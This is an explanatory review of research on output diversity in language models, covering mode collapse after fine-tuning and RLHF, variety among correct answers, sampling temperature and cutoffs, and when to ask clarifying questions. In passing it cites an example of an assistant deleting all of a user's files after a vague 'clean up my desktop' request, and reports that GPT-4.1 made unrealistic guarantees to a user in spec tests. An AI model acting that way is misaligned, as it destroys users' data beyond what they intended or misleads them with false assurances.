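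On questions with one correct answer, the generic requests and the higher temperatures produced about two different answers on average, so at least one was wrong. With the category step, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently gave one answer. That answer could still be wrong, since nearly all these questions came from a benchmark on which GPT-4o scores below 40%.

On the mathematics problems, generic requests did not produce different methods, while the category step produced two or three. For every model, the category step also gave more variety than generic requests on all four kinds of open-ended task. It made no significant difference for naming a country or rolling a die, presumably because what counts as "different" is already clear in those tasks.

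The method depends on the model categorizing each prompt correctly. The three commercial models matched the human labels 82% to 86% of the time, but Llama 3.1 8B matched them 56% of the time and Mistral 7B 46%. More than half of Mistral's prompts therefore came with an instruction meant for another kind of task. Some of these errors are harmless, but Jain and colleagues warn that a model that gives the wrong kind of variety in response to a history question could misrepresent events.

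They also argue that the familiar trade-off between variety and quality may come partly from poor measurement. When they measured variety by vocabulary and quality with a general reward model, GPT-4o's more varied replies scored much worse. The drop in quality almost disappeared when they measured variety by meaningful differences and quality with a checklist written for each prompt. The drop was more noticeable for the two open-weight models.

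This test is somewhat circular, because the judges looked for the same differences that the instructions had told the models to produce. A small study offers some independent support. Half of its 22 participants labelled 105 pairs of replies as the same or different without seeing the eight definitions. The language-model judges' labels correlated at 0.90 to 0.94 with this group's majority votes, compared with 0.78 for an embedding-based measure. People agreed with one another least about creative writing, where variety matters most.

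### Models that vary too much

If breadth should fit the request, a model's replies can vary too little or too much. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures this with the collision probability, the chance that two independent replies to the same prompt match. This equals Σ p(y)², where p(y) is the probability of answer y. The ratio R is the model's collision probability divided by that of the people it should resemble. The model repeats itself too much if R is above 1 and varies too much if R is below 1.

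Suppose residents split 50%, 30% and 20% over the three positions on car-free streets. Their collision probability is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04, or 0.38.

| Model's split | Collision probability | R |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 5%, 5% | 0.815 | 2.14 |
| One third each | 0.333 | 0.88 |
| 20%, 30%, 50% | 0.38 | 1 |

The last model has the right amount of variety but swaps the most and least popular positions, an error that neither R nor generation space size detects.

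A short formula shows why supervised fine-tuning can err on either side. Let C(p) be the target's collision probability, C(q) the fitted model's, and b(y) the average error in the model's probability for answer y over repeated training runs. Then the average gap is

E[C(q)] − C(p) = V + Σ b(y)² + 2 Σ p(y) b(y),

where V is the total variance of the fitted probabilities from run to run. The first two terms are never negative, so they push the model towards repetition. The third is negative when the model gives popular answers too little probability, and it can outweigh the others. For the model that splits its answers evenly, V is zero if every run gives the same result, the second term is 0.047 and the third is −0.093. The gap is therefore about −0.047, which means too much variety.

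The researchers tested four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, two from the Gemma family and two from Qwen3.5. The models answered questions from three large opinion surveys in the role of particular demographic groups. Before fine-tuning, three of the four offered roughly one-third to two-thirds of the variety of real respondents (median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92). After training on more than about 3,000 human answers, all four were within 10% of the human level on all three surveys.

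Fine-tuning on small datasets could move a model away from the human level. Qwen3.5-2B started close to that level, but early fine-tuning raised its ratio to 2.22 on one survey before more data brought it back down.

The clearest cases of excess variety came from programming. Each model wrote 32 programs per problem, and the team compared how much their structure varied with the variation among human-written programs that had passed the problem's tests. Before fine-tuning, the median ratio of model to human variety ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, with both Qwen models too varied and both Gemma models too uniform. Training on the human programs moved all four models' ratios towards 1. Some of Qwen's extra variety may have come from failed attempts, because the models' programs had to parse as Python but didn't have to be correct.

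The paper also proves that the gap between the two collision probabilities is at most the square root of KL(p ‖ q), the forward divergence from the target to the model. If that divergence is 0.01, the gap cannot exceed 0.1. Supervised fine-tuning on enough data from the target reduces this divergence, so it should correct both kinds of error. However, the proof requires a target distribution. A survey provides one, but it's much harder to say what the target should be for a poem about rain.

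### Choosing, listing or asking

When a request could mean several things, a model can choose the most likely meaning, cover several in one reply, or ask the user. In the earlier example with four kinds of reply, always choosing the most popular kind satisfied 55% of users, and listing three kinds would include what 90% wanted. A clarifying question could in principle serve everyone, but every user would have to go through an extra exchange, including the 55% who would have been satisfied with the most popular kind.

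Suppose the likeliest meaning is right with probability p, acting on a wrong one costs L, and a question costs c. If the user's answer settles the matter, asking beats choosing when

(1 − p) L > c.

Suppose the most likely reading of a request is right 95% of the time, and a clarifying question would take the user 20 seconds to answer. If the user would spend two minutes revising an email after a wrong guess, guessing wastes six seconds of their time on average, so the model should write the email without asking. The model should ask first if a wrong guess would delete files that take five hours to restore, because guessing would then waste 15 minutes on average.

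The same concern appears in the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave (OpenAI, 2025). In one example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. OpenAI wanted the assistant to identify which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intentions, and to ask questions where appropriate.

To apply the rule, a model has to notice that a request is ambiguous. Yu and colleagues tested whether their measures could help with this, using 1,740 prompts that another team had sorted by whether they needed clarification. Only the version of EigenScore with a separate embedding model was significantly higher for the ambiguous prompts in all five models. The internal version was significantly higher in three.

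A statistically significant difference in average scores can still be too small to reliably tell ambiguous prompts from clear ones. If about half the prompts were ambiguous, the reported statistics imply a difference of only 0.13 to 0.31 standard deviations. With roughly bell-shaped scores, a random ambiguous prompt would score higher than a random clear one only 54% to 59% of the time. A model that relied on this score alone would often ask for clarification when it wasn't needed and often fail to ask when it was.

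The researchers also looked at when models ask clarifying questions. They drew ten replies to each ambiguous prompt and had GPT-4o check whether at least one contained such a question. In all five models, both versions of EigenScore were higher for the prompts that led to questions. Part of this link may be automatic, because a mixture of questions and answers is more spread out in meaning than ten answers. The experiment did not test whether the questions helped users, which would require comparing their results with and without the questions.

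High variety in a model's replies is not by itself a good reason to ask a clarifying question. The replies may vary because the user left out something important, as in a request for an email with no recipient or purpose. They may also vary because many answers are equally good, and someone who wants a random city would find it absurd to be asked which one. Or the model may not know the answer, and then it should say so, since the user probably doesn't know either.

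### Developers' rules for ambiguous requests

OpenAI has long instructed its models to ask clarifying questions. An earlier version of its Model Spec included the rule "state assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", according to the blogger Mowshowitz's list in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. This rule was a guideline, the weakest kind, which the context of a conversation can override.

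OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, organised around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions to use good judgement where instructions don't cover the situation. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new text with the previous version. By this account, a model should follow both the letter and the spirit of a request, and cover all the plausible meanings of an ambiguous one if it can. It should also seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative, and check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection.

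Covering every meaning of a request works for a question about symptoms or software settings. It works less well for a short story, and it does not work when the model has to either delete a file or keep it.

The new version also has a subsection on context, which explains how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people want (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Mowshowitz adds that the model should not overgeneralise from this evidence or let it override the details of a request. A known vegetarian who asks for dinner ideas probably wants vegetarian ones, but may also ask for a beef recipe for a guest.

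OpenAI warns against models that follow instructions only literally, because they are of little use in cases the user did not foresee. It also warns against the opposite mistake, where a model "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" and so replaces the user's judgement with its own. When a user is about to send an angry email, for instance, the model can mention that they might regret it, but it should not treat its prediction as the user's decision.

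Mowshowitz contrasts these rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue. The difference matters for ambiguous requests because no list of rules can anticipate them all. Mowshowitz also complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

Models may not behave as their developers' written rules say they should. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that OpenAI acknowledges its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements from such documents and found that adherence was inconsistent. In one case, GPT-4.1 made unrealistic guarantees to a user although its rules call for rational optimism. These tests covered general behaviour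 and did not focus on ambiguous requests.

### When the same words hide different intentions

Any rule that sets breadth from a request's wording will treat identical requests the same way. "Name one Spanish-speaking country" might come from someone solving a crossword, who needs one answer, or from a teacher's program that sends the request thirty times to make thirty different worksheets. Jain and colleagues' method would put both requests in the same category, and so would a perfect measure of generation space size.

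The model's uncertainty about who is asking does little harm in this case. If Mexico, Peru and Spain are equally good answers, varying the reply helps the teacher a lot and doesn't hurt the person who asks once. The view that breadth should fit the request is most convincing for requests like this, where a model can vary its replies without knowing who is asking.

Advice is harder because some replies are more welcome than others, so varying them satisfies fewer of the people who ask only once. A request for a good Mother's Day gift could come from someone who wants one safe suggestion or someone who has already rejected the usual ones. Jain and colleagues' table lists different views as the meaningful kind of variety for advice, but it can't be used to determine how often a model should give up the popular suggestion for a less common one. Context or a clarifying question could show which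 kind of user is asking. Using context also carries a risk, because in earlier tests replies covered fewer views once a user had revealed a belief.

Someone also has to choose the target. Yu and colleagues' pairs show which of two requests is broader, but not how broad either should be. The survey experiments moved models towards the answers of the people whose data the researchers chose, and different surveys would have moved them towards different answers. Under OpenAI's rules, developers direct their applications within the company's limits, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by the company and the developer. A company running a support desk can therefore ask for consistent replies, one running a brainstorming tool can ask for varied ones, and users can ask for either.

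## How much of the lost variety was wrong answers?

Researchers can test whether narrowing mostly removes bad answers by checking which replies disappear. For several years, though, they mostly measured how similar a model's replies were to each other, and they can't determine from similarity alone whether the lost replies were good or bad.

### Early reports of mode collapse

The term "mode collapse" became popular through *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a blog post from the AI safety company Conjecture. The post compared davinci, OpenAI's original GPT-3 base model, with text-davinci-002, a later version that followed instructions. Given the prompt "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 almost always answered that there is no one answer to the question, and it often gave its chosen tokens probabilities above 99%. Davinci's replies varied widely. When someone rewrote part of text-davinci-002's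 reply and had the model continue from there, it usually produced nearly the same ending.

When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42. Text-davinci-002 put far more probability on 97 than on any other number.

These examples show different kinds of loss. Every integer in the range is a valid reply, so the preference for 97 reduces variety among valid replies. But bugs are real, so a model that keeps replying that there is no one answer has settled on a bad reply and almost stopped giving the good one.

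The original title of *Mysteries of mode collapse* attributed the collapse to RLHF. The post now opens with a correction, citing several credible sources who reported that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* explains that OpenAI used supervised fine-tuning on replies written by people and on highly rated replies from models. OpenAI did use RLHF to train the next model, text-davinci-003. The best-known early evidence against RLHF therefore came from a model trained another way, although human ratings had shaped that model's training data.

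A follow-up post from 2023, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, repeated the random-number test on text-davinci-003 and did not find the collapse onto 97. Across several prompts, the base model was not consistently more varied than the tuned ones. Commenters objected that the test covered only the next token. A model can have many plausible words at each step and still end every story the same way, such as with a wedding, and one commenter found text-davinci-003's poems far more alike than its predecessor's. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* later measured variety in token predictions and in whole outputs separately, and found that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affected the two differently.

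### Clear narrowing in summaries, no clear result for instructions

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained Meta's LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with RLHF. For each of 500 posts, they drew 16 summaries from each version at temperature 1.

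The RLHF summaries of a post were much more alike than the supervised ones in both wording and meaning. On a third measure, which checks how often sentences contradict or imply each other, the two models scored about the same. RLHF summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike, which suggests that the model had adopted a general style. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the RLHF summaries overall. But the team did not measure variety among the good summaries alone, so the experiment cannot show how much of the lost variety was worth having.

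When Kirk and colleagues raised the KL penalty, the summaries became worse and less varied. This conflicts with the formula for the optimum, under which a stronger penalty keeps a model closer to its varied starting point. The loss of variety may therefore come more from the course of training than from the optimum that training aims for.

They also tried the diversity measures on instruction-following models and saw no meaningful differences. They suspected the measures were at fault, since these suit outputs of about a sentence and most are distorted by RLHF models' longer replies. The comparison may also have been unfair, because the supervised model had learned from replies written by text-davinci-003 and may already have picked up an RLHF model's narrowness. The null result is therefore weak evidence that preference tuning preserves variety in instruction-following.

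### Following one model family through training

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied 13 versions of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters. One was the base model, and the other 12 came from three training routes:

- The Think route teaches the model to write out its reasoning before answering. It starts with supervised fine-tuning on reasoning text from two teacher models, followed by DPO and reinforcement learning.
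- The Instruct route has the same three stages but uses data from a broader set of sources.
- The RL-Zero route applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Its six versions had different rewards, such as for correct mathematics, working code or obeying constraints.

The researchers tested all 13 on 15 tasks, including summarising, mathematics, programming, story writing and questions on which people's values differ. They drew 16 replies per prompt and used about 500 prompts for most tasks.

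They used four measures of variety. The main one turns each reply into an embedding and averages the distance in meaning between pairs of replies. It is 0 when all the replies mean the same and close to 1 when they have little in common. The Vendi score converts the same embeddings into an effective number of different replies. Sixteen identical replies score 1, sixteen unrelated ones score 16, and eight copies each of two unrelated replies score 2. Because these two measures share embeddings, agreement between them is not independent confirmation. The other two are based on word sequences and on contradictions between replies.

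The table shows how the average distance in meaning changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's.

| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | | | −7% | 93% |

Think and Instruct finished with almost the same amount of variety but lost it at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the training data. In their account, Think was fine-tuned on text from two related teachers, which covers a small range and left DPO little variety to remove, while Instruct's broader data left more. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is correlational because they did not change the data while holding everything else fixed.

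Supervised fine-tuning can also pass on a loss of variety from an earlier model. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an overview on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, points out that developers often train new models on ChatGPT's output, and that these models then copy its sameness even without RLHF of their own. Preference tuning may therefore be partly responsible even for a large loss at the supervised stage, if it narrowed the models that wrote the training data.

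The RL-Zero runs had no KL penalty and kept 93% of the base model's variety. This is consistent with the proof that reinforcement learning without the penalty eventually settles on one answer, because the proof applies to training that continues long enough, and developers stop much earlier. Variety is also easy to keep when training changes little else, and these models had improved much less than Instruct and Think. The four main RL-Zero versions answered 50% to 61% of GSM8K's grade-school mathematics problems correctly on one attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. A judge model rated their stories about as good as the base model's.

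How much variety a model kept also depended on the type of reward. The version rewarded for obeying constraints kept 99% of the base model's variety on average, compared with 88% for the version rewarded for working code.

In story writing, two measures of variety fell after training and a third rose. The distance in meaning fell from 0.54 in the base model to 0.20 in both Think and Instruct, and the effective number of different stories out of 16 fell from 6.9 to 2.6. The measure of word sequences, however, rose from 0.23 to about 0.8. The base model's stories may have covered more subjects while repeating many of the same phrases, and the tuned models' stories may have covered fewer subjects with less repetition. Anyone who counted only distinct phrases would have concluded that training made the stories more varied.

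The researchers also had the Think model answer without reasoning, to test whether reasoning first was making its answers alike. Variety increased mainly in summaries. For news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, the distance in meaning between summaries rose from 0.09 to 0.22, but the share of summaries that the judge preferred to the reference summary fell from 98% to 50%. Much of the recovered variety seems to have come with worse summaries, as the reliability-first view predicts.

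### Variety among all answers and among correct ones

For the six tasks whose answers a program can check, the researchers measured variety among all 16 replies and again among only the correct ones. If training removed only errors, variety would fall among all replies but stay the same among the correct ones. If training also made the correct replies less varied, both measures would fall.

This table compares the base model with the final Instruct model on five of the tasks. IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, such as avoiding commas. In HumanEval and MBPP, the model writes short Python programs, and a program counts as correct if it passes the tests.

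| Task | Base, all | Base, correct | Instruct, all | Instruct, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 |
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.074 |
| Algebra | 0.146 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| MBPP | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 |
| HumanEval | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 |

On HumanEval, the base model's outputs were extremely varied, but most of that variety came from broken programs, which left little among the working programs for training to remove. On IFEval, the base model's correct replies were almost as varied as all its replies together, and training more than halved the variety of the correct replies.

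Karouzos and colleagues calculate the share of lost variety that came from a narrower range of correct answers. It was about 83% on IFEval, 57% to 64% on the mathematics tasks, 38% on MBPP and under 10% on HumanEval. Their results support Lake and colleagues' account on some tasks and the critics' on others.

The ranking makes sense. Thousands of quite different texts contain no commas, so a model asked to avoid commas can lose much more valid variety than one asked for a short program with a fixed purpose.

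IFEval checks only whether a reply meets the constraints, and base models often ignore the rest of the request. Some of the "correct" variety that training removed on IFEval was therefore probably useless, so the 83% figure may be too high.

The HumanEval figure depends on few problems. Variety among correct programs can be measured only on problems a model solves at least twice, and in one set of the paper's results, the base model solved just 14% of the 164 problems, about 23, in 16 attempts. Those are probably the easiest problems, which may allow few different solutions. The tuned models were compared on a much larger set of problems.

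The MBPP figure depends on the method. Dividing the drop among correct replies by the drop among all replies in the table gives 62% for MBPP, well above the reported 38%. The same calculation still gives 91% for IFEval and 10% for HumanEval. A separate measure of how programs are built supports a larger share for MBPP. On MBPP, the average structural distance between correct programs was 0.93 for the base model, 0.69 for Instruct and 0.59 for Think. On HumanEval, it was 0.59, 0.59 and 0.53.

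A share can also be large because the total is small. On GSM8K, the base model's correct answers had an effective variety of only 1.7 different replies, and the final Think model's had 1.3. Each problem has one right answer, so correct replies vary only in how they explain it. Losing some of that variety matters less than losing half the variety in replies to open-ended instructions.

The same comparison at each stage of the Instruct route suggests that preference tuning is not always the main cause of the narrowing. Supervised fine-tuning accounted for about 90% of the narrowing among correct replies on IFEval and about 70% on MBPP. On algebra it accounted for 15%, and most of the rest occurred during DPO. An explanation based on rewards or on raters' preference for familiar text therefore fits the algebra result better than the other two, unless the fine-tuning data already reflected the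 same preferences.

### Better single answers, less benefit from many

GPT-4.1 mini, which judged the tasks without a checkable answer, rated stories from the final Think and Instruct models better than the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. Part of this gap exists because a base model handles a bare request poorly, and a worse story is not necessarily an invalid one. Most of the improvement came early, with Instruct's stories already winning 93% of the time after supervised fine-tuning alone. The later stages added four percentage points, while the distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.28 to 0.20.

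The trade-off between variety and quality was better for news summaries from the XSum dataset. The distance between Instruct's summaries fell from 0.28 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.08 after DPO, while its win rate against reference summaries rose from 52% to 94%. A short summary of a given article has fewer good versions than a story does, so a model's summaries can become much more uniform without losing as many versions that readers would want.

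Losing variety makes it less useful to draw many samples. In majority voting, a common technique, the model answers the same problem several times and the user takes the most frequent answer. With 16 answers on GSM8K, voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points, from 56% to 80%, but raised the Think model's by only 0.4 points, to 93.4%. This comparison exaggerates the effect of lost variety, because the Think model was already right 93% of the time and had little room to improve. It was still 13 points more accurate than the base model after voting.

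A fairer comparison uses models with similar accuracy. On algebra problems, the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics and the Think model answering without its reasoning were both right about 49% of the time. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as varied, and voting raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model. The larger gain may come from more varied mistakes rather than from the variety among correct answers. Voting helps most when wrong answers are spread over many values, because the right answer can then win with less than half the votes, and a model with varied explanations probably makes varied mistakes too.

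Similar trade-offs appear between the tuned models. On HumanEval, Think solved 88% of problems on the first attempt and Instruct solved 81%, but given 16 attempts, Instruct solved 98% and Think solved 96%.

Training can also remove correct answers. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, the base model produced at least one correct answer in 16 attempts for 28.5% of the questions, while Think and Instruct did so for only about 19%. Accuracy on a single attempt barely changed, from 10% for the base model to between 8% and 9% for the other two. Voting, which picks the most frequent answer, slightly lowered accuracy for all three because that answer was often the misconception. As in the "are bugs real?" example, a model that becomes more certain of a wrong answer is less likely to produce the right one in repeated attempts.

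### The same split in other models

Olmo 3 is only one model family, and other developers may train their models differently. Experiments on Alibaba's Qwen models address a narrower version of the question by testing how reinforcement learning on mathematics problems affects correct solutions.

Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B on 1,500 GSM8K problems, using either GRPO without a KL penalty or rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which the model makes eight attempts and learns to imitate its shortest correct one. GRPO reduced the number of different final answers per problem by 1.3, while rejection-sampling fine-tuning increased it by about 0.5. Each problem has only one correct answer, so all the others were wrong, and losing wrong answers is a clear improvement.

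But the correct solutions were also less varied after GRPO. The researchers pooled the correct solutions to each problem and calculated what fraction of their three-word sequences were unique. This fraction was 15% lower after GRPO than after rejection-sampling fine-tuning. It was still 14% lower when they cut all solutions to the same length, so GRPO's longer solutions are not the main explanation.

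A further comparison used equal numbers of wrong answers per problem to check whether GRPO's mistakes had become more repetitive or merely rarer. The gap in variety shrank to between 2% and 3%. Most of the original gap in final answers therefore came from GRPO's higher accuracy, as defenders of preference tuning would expect, but the correct solutions had also become more alike.

The model was right on 63% of single attempts after GRPO and 57% after the other method. With 32 attempts per problem, it solved about 97% of the problems at least once after either method, so pass@32 did not reflect the difference between the two sets of correct solutions. Rath and colleagues measured the wording of correct solutions, and did so in only two of the three training runs, so their result does not show that the model lost any methods of solving problems.

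That experiment compares two training methods, whereas *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) compares an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model before and after GRPO, counting only problems with at least two correct solutions out of eight. On GSM8K, the variety of wording among correct solutions fell from 0.45 to 0.29, and an embedding-based measure of variety halved. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, variety of wording fell from 0.55 to 0.47 and the embedding measure fell by about 40%. The loss of variety among correct solutions is therefore not unique to Olmo, though the Qwen model had already been instruction-tuned before GRPO.

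### Which answers disappeared

A drop in the average distance between replies shows how much variety was lost but not which perspectives disappeared, a limit that Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge in their own measures. A model's replies could be far apart in meaning and still omit an important view.

The loss of variety matters most for questions of value, where replies can't be sorted into correct and incorrect. On PRISM, a collection of conversations with people from many countries that includes contested topics, the distance in meaning between replies fell from 0.41 in the base model to 0.09 in both final models. The judge preferred the tuned replies more than 90% of the time. Neither number measures whether the final models still express the views that the base model expressed.

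The study sampled all 13 models at temperature 0.6 with a top-p cutoff of 0.95, which makes the comparison fair but discards the rarest replies. The base model was somewhat more varied at its own recommended settings, with an average distance of 0.37 instead of 0.32, so the reported losses may be slightly too small.

For problems with checkable answers, *EliteReplay* (2026) proposes a more direct measure called strategy retention. This is the fraction of the base model's correct strategies that the trained model still produces, calculated on questions the base model solved in at least two distinct ways. Suppose the base model has three ways of solving a counting problem (listing the cases, using a formula and drawing a diagram) and the trained model uses only the formula. Retention is then one third, even if the trained model words its solutions differently each time. The result depends on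 how many replies the researchers sample, since a strategy that appears once in a thousand replies will usually look lost in a sample of 16.

A similar test for questions of value would need a list of views to look for. The base model's replies could supply one, but that list would leave out any view the model rarely expressed. The viewpoints in Poole-Dayan and colleagues' Overton benchmark would make a better list, because they came from people rather than from a model.

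## Can prompts or sampling settings bring the missing replies back?

A model that has stopped giving a valid reply may still be able to produce it. If a higher temperature or a differently worded request brings the reply back, users can recover much of the lost variety themselves; otherwise, developers have to fix the problem in training. So far, changing the sampling settings has mostly helped little, while asking for several replies at once has worked much better.

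### Why raising the temperature often fails

A higher temperature narrows the gaps between tokens' probabilities, so rare valid tokens become more likely, but so do invalid ones, which are usually far more numerous. Verine and colleagues estimated how many tokens are acceptable at a typical step by counting those that make up the top 90% of a strong model's probability. The estimates were 0.03% of the vocabulary in competition programming and 3.9% in story writing. Counting the top 99% raised them to 8% and 25%, so they are rough, but most of the vocabulary was unsuitable either way.

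To measure the effect, the researchers compare the model's distribution Q with a target distribution P, which describes how often each good reply should appear. In the simplest definitions, precision is the probability that Q gives to replies that are possible under P, and recall is the probability that P gives to replies that are possible under Q. Without a cutoff, this kind of recall equals 1 at any temperature above zero, so they use graded versions, with an adjustable number λ:

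precision = Σ min(λP(y), Q(y)), and recall = Σ min(P(y), Q(y)/λ).

Precision uses high values of λ, and recall uses low ones. At λ = 0.5, for example, recall counts a reply in full if the model gives it at least half its target probability, and in part if it gives less.

Verine and colleagues use an example with an artificial vocabulary of 100 tokens, 20 of them valid. In a simplified version with a single step, suppose each valid token should have a probability of 5%. The model instead gives 8% to each of ten common valid tokens and 1.5% to each of ten rare ones, and spreads the last 5% over the 80 invalid tokens.

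| Temperature | Each common valid token | Each rare valid token | All invalid tokens together | Recall at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0% | 1.5% | 5% | 80% |
| 1.5 | 6.1% | 2.0% | 19% | 90% |
| 2 | 4.7% | 2.0% | 33% | 90% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 1.8% | 50% | 86% |
| 5 | 2.1% | 1.5% | 64% | 72% |

As the temperature increases, recall rises to a peak just below 2 and then falls. At that peak, a rare valid token is only a third more likely than at the starting temperature, while an invalid token is more than six times as likely.

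Longer replies make this worse. If every step of a ten-token reply looks like this one, the chance that all the tokens are valid falls from 60% at a temperature of 1 to under 2% at a temperature of 2. Even a valid reply made of five common and five rare tokens is only about a third as likely at the higher temperature.

Real models behaved similarly. When Verine and colleagues trained a model to write multiplication problems with two-digit numbers, recall rose with temperature and then fell to zero. In story writing and competition programming, recall rose little or not at all before falling. They conclude that temperature is useful for adjusting variety only if training has already given the model broad coverage.

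### Valid tokens far down the ranking

A cutoff could in principle make high temperatures safe by removing the invalid tokens, but only if the valid ones rank above them. Banayeeanzade and colleagues call a model order-calibrated at a given point in a reply if every valid next token is at least as likely as every invalid one. They call it shape-calibrated if each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid replies it can lead to. Four US states begin with "New", two with "North" and one with "Texas". If each of these words is one token, a shape-calibrated model asked for a random state would give them probabilities of 8%, 4% and 2%.

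Nobody has a list of the valid tokens for a short story, so the researchers estimated validity as follows:

1. Stop a partly written reply at a random point.
2. Force the model to continue with a particular token, then let it finish the reply by always choosing the likeliest token.
3. Have another language model score the result from 1 to 10 for grammar, meaning and overall quality.
4. Label the token valid if the scores are high enough.

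One test varied the token after "In", the opening of a story by Qwen3.5-35B. The token ranked 201st led to a good story set in "Obsidian City", but the one ranked 208th produced "Ineeded to write a story, so I did." The 507th led to a story that opened with "Inebriated by the scent of rain on hot asphalt" and received full marks, while the 508th put foreign characters into an English sentence. Even the token ranked 10,002nd led to a story that scored 10. A cutoff strict enough to exclude the bad tokens would also exclude many good ones.

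Some of these labels are wrong, because the judge makes mistakes and a good token can fail if the model finishes the reply badly. But the results barely changed when the researchers used ten random completions per token instead of the most likely one.

Across 14 models, the researchers found that poor order and shape calibration limited variety. Larger models ranked tokens slightly better overall. But a cutoff strict enough to keep the selection at least 80% valid still excluded most of the valid continuations, and larger models did not consistently do better. The comparison of model sizes averages over only three prompts and positions, so small differences between models mean little.

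To test whether the excluded tokens mattered, the researchers built a filter that used the validity labels to allow only valid tokens for the first two steps, after which the model continued normally. Among settings that kept at least 80% of replies valid, the average distance in meaning between replies was 0.40 with the filter, compared with 0.33 for the best top-k setting, 0.29 for min-p, and 0.25 for both top-p and no cutoff. The scores varied widely, so the advantage over top-k is uncertain, but the result suggests that models can write good replies that ordinary cutoffs exclude. The filter is impractical because each token it considers requires generating and checking a whole reply.

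### How small losses multiply

When a sampling cutoff removes valid continuations at each step, the shares it keeps multiply. If it keeps 80% of them at each of 20 steps, the model can still produce only about 1% of the valid replies (0.8²⁰).

A looser cutoff would keep more valid replies, but it would also let in more invalid tokens, and the risk of picking one accumulates over the steps. Suppose that at each of 20 steps, any cutoff that keeps the chance of picking an invalid token below 2% discards at least a fifth of the valid continuations. If at least 90% of finished replies must be valid, the cutoff can be looser at no more than five steps, because six would leave at most 0.98⁶, or about 89%, of replies valid. The other 15 steps each discard at least a fifth of the valid continuations, so the model can still produce at most 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5%, of the valid replies.

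Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let m be the number of imperfect steps and v the required share of valid replies. At each imperfect step, a cutoff with a precision of at least e^−η must have a recall of at most e^−ρ. Then

reachable share ≤ exp(−ρ [m − ln(1/v)/η]),

as long as the bracket is positive. For a fixed standard of validity, the reachable share therefore shrinks exponentially as the number of imperfect steps grows. The formula gives 3.7% for the example, slightly more than 3.5%, because it allows a fractional number of looser steps.

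The theorem assumes that the sampler draws evenly from all the tokens it keeps. Real samplers draw according to the model's probabilities, so an invalid token far down the ranking rarely appears. A model with no cutoff can therefore give valid replies most of the time and still be able to produce every valid reply, although it will almost never produce the rare ones. The theorem rules out a cutoff that makes all the valid replies about equally likely while keeping invalid ones rare.

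A small share of the valid replies can still include very many replies. With five valid tokens at each of 20 steps, there are about 95 trillion valid replies, and keeping four of the five at each step leaves about a trillion. The loss matters if the discarded replies contain different ideas, not just different wordings. The filter experiment suggests that some do, since its replies differed more in meaning.

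### Good rankings with the wrong probabilities

A model can rank every valid token above the invalid ones and still lack variety. Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for a random US state and, at each step, kept only as many of the top-ranked tokens as there were valid ones. With a suitable temperature, this cutoff achieved full validity and full diversity. The model had therefore ranked the valid tokens above all the others, and its replies were narrow because it spread probability unevenly among them. Ordinary cutoffs did worse because their rules do not reliably find where the valid tokens end.

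In a harder task, the models tested had to generate random numbers whose total could not exceed a limit. Even the special cutoff was not enough there, which means some invalid tokens ranked above valid ones.

A second theorem covers models that rank tokens perfectly. It assumes that probability falls by a constant factor from each rank to the next, and that users can change only the temperature. High validity then requires a steep fall, which also concentrates probability on the first few valid tokens. With ten valid tokens per step and 95% validity, Div is at most 0.74 for a one-token reply, 0.40 for three tokens and 0.05 for ten. Real distributions do not follow this pattern exactly, but Olmo 3 7B's trade-off between validity and diversity also worsened as lists of random digits grew from two digits to four.

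The model can therefore still produce the missing replies to a request like naming a random US state, but the usual sampling controls are a poor way to get them.

### Asking for several replies with probabilities

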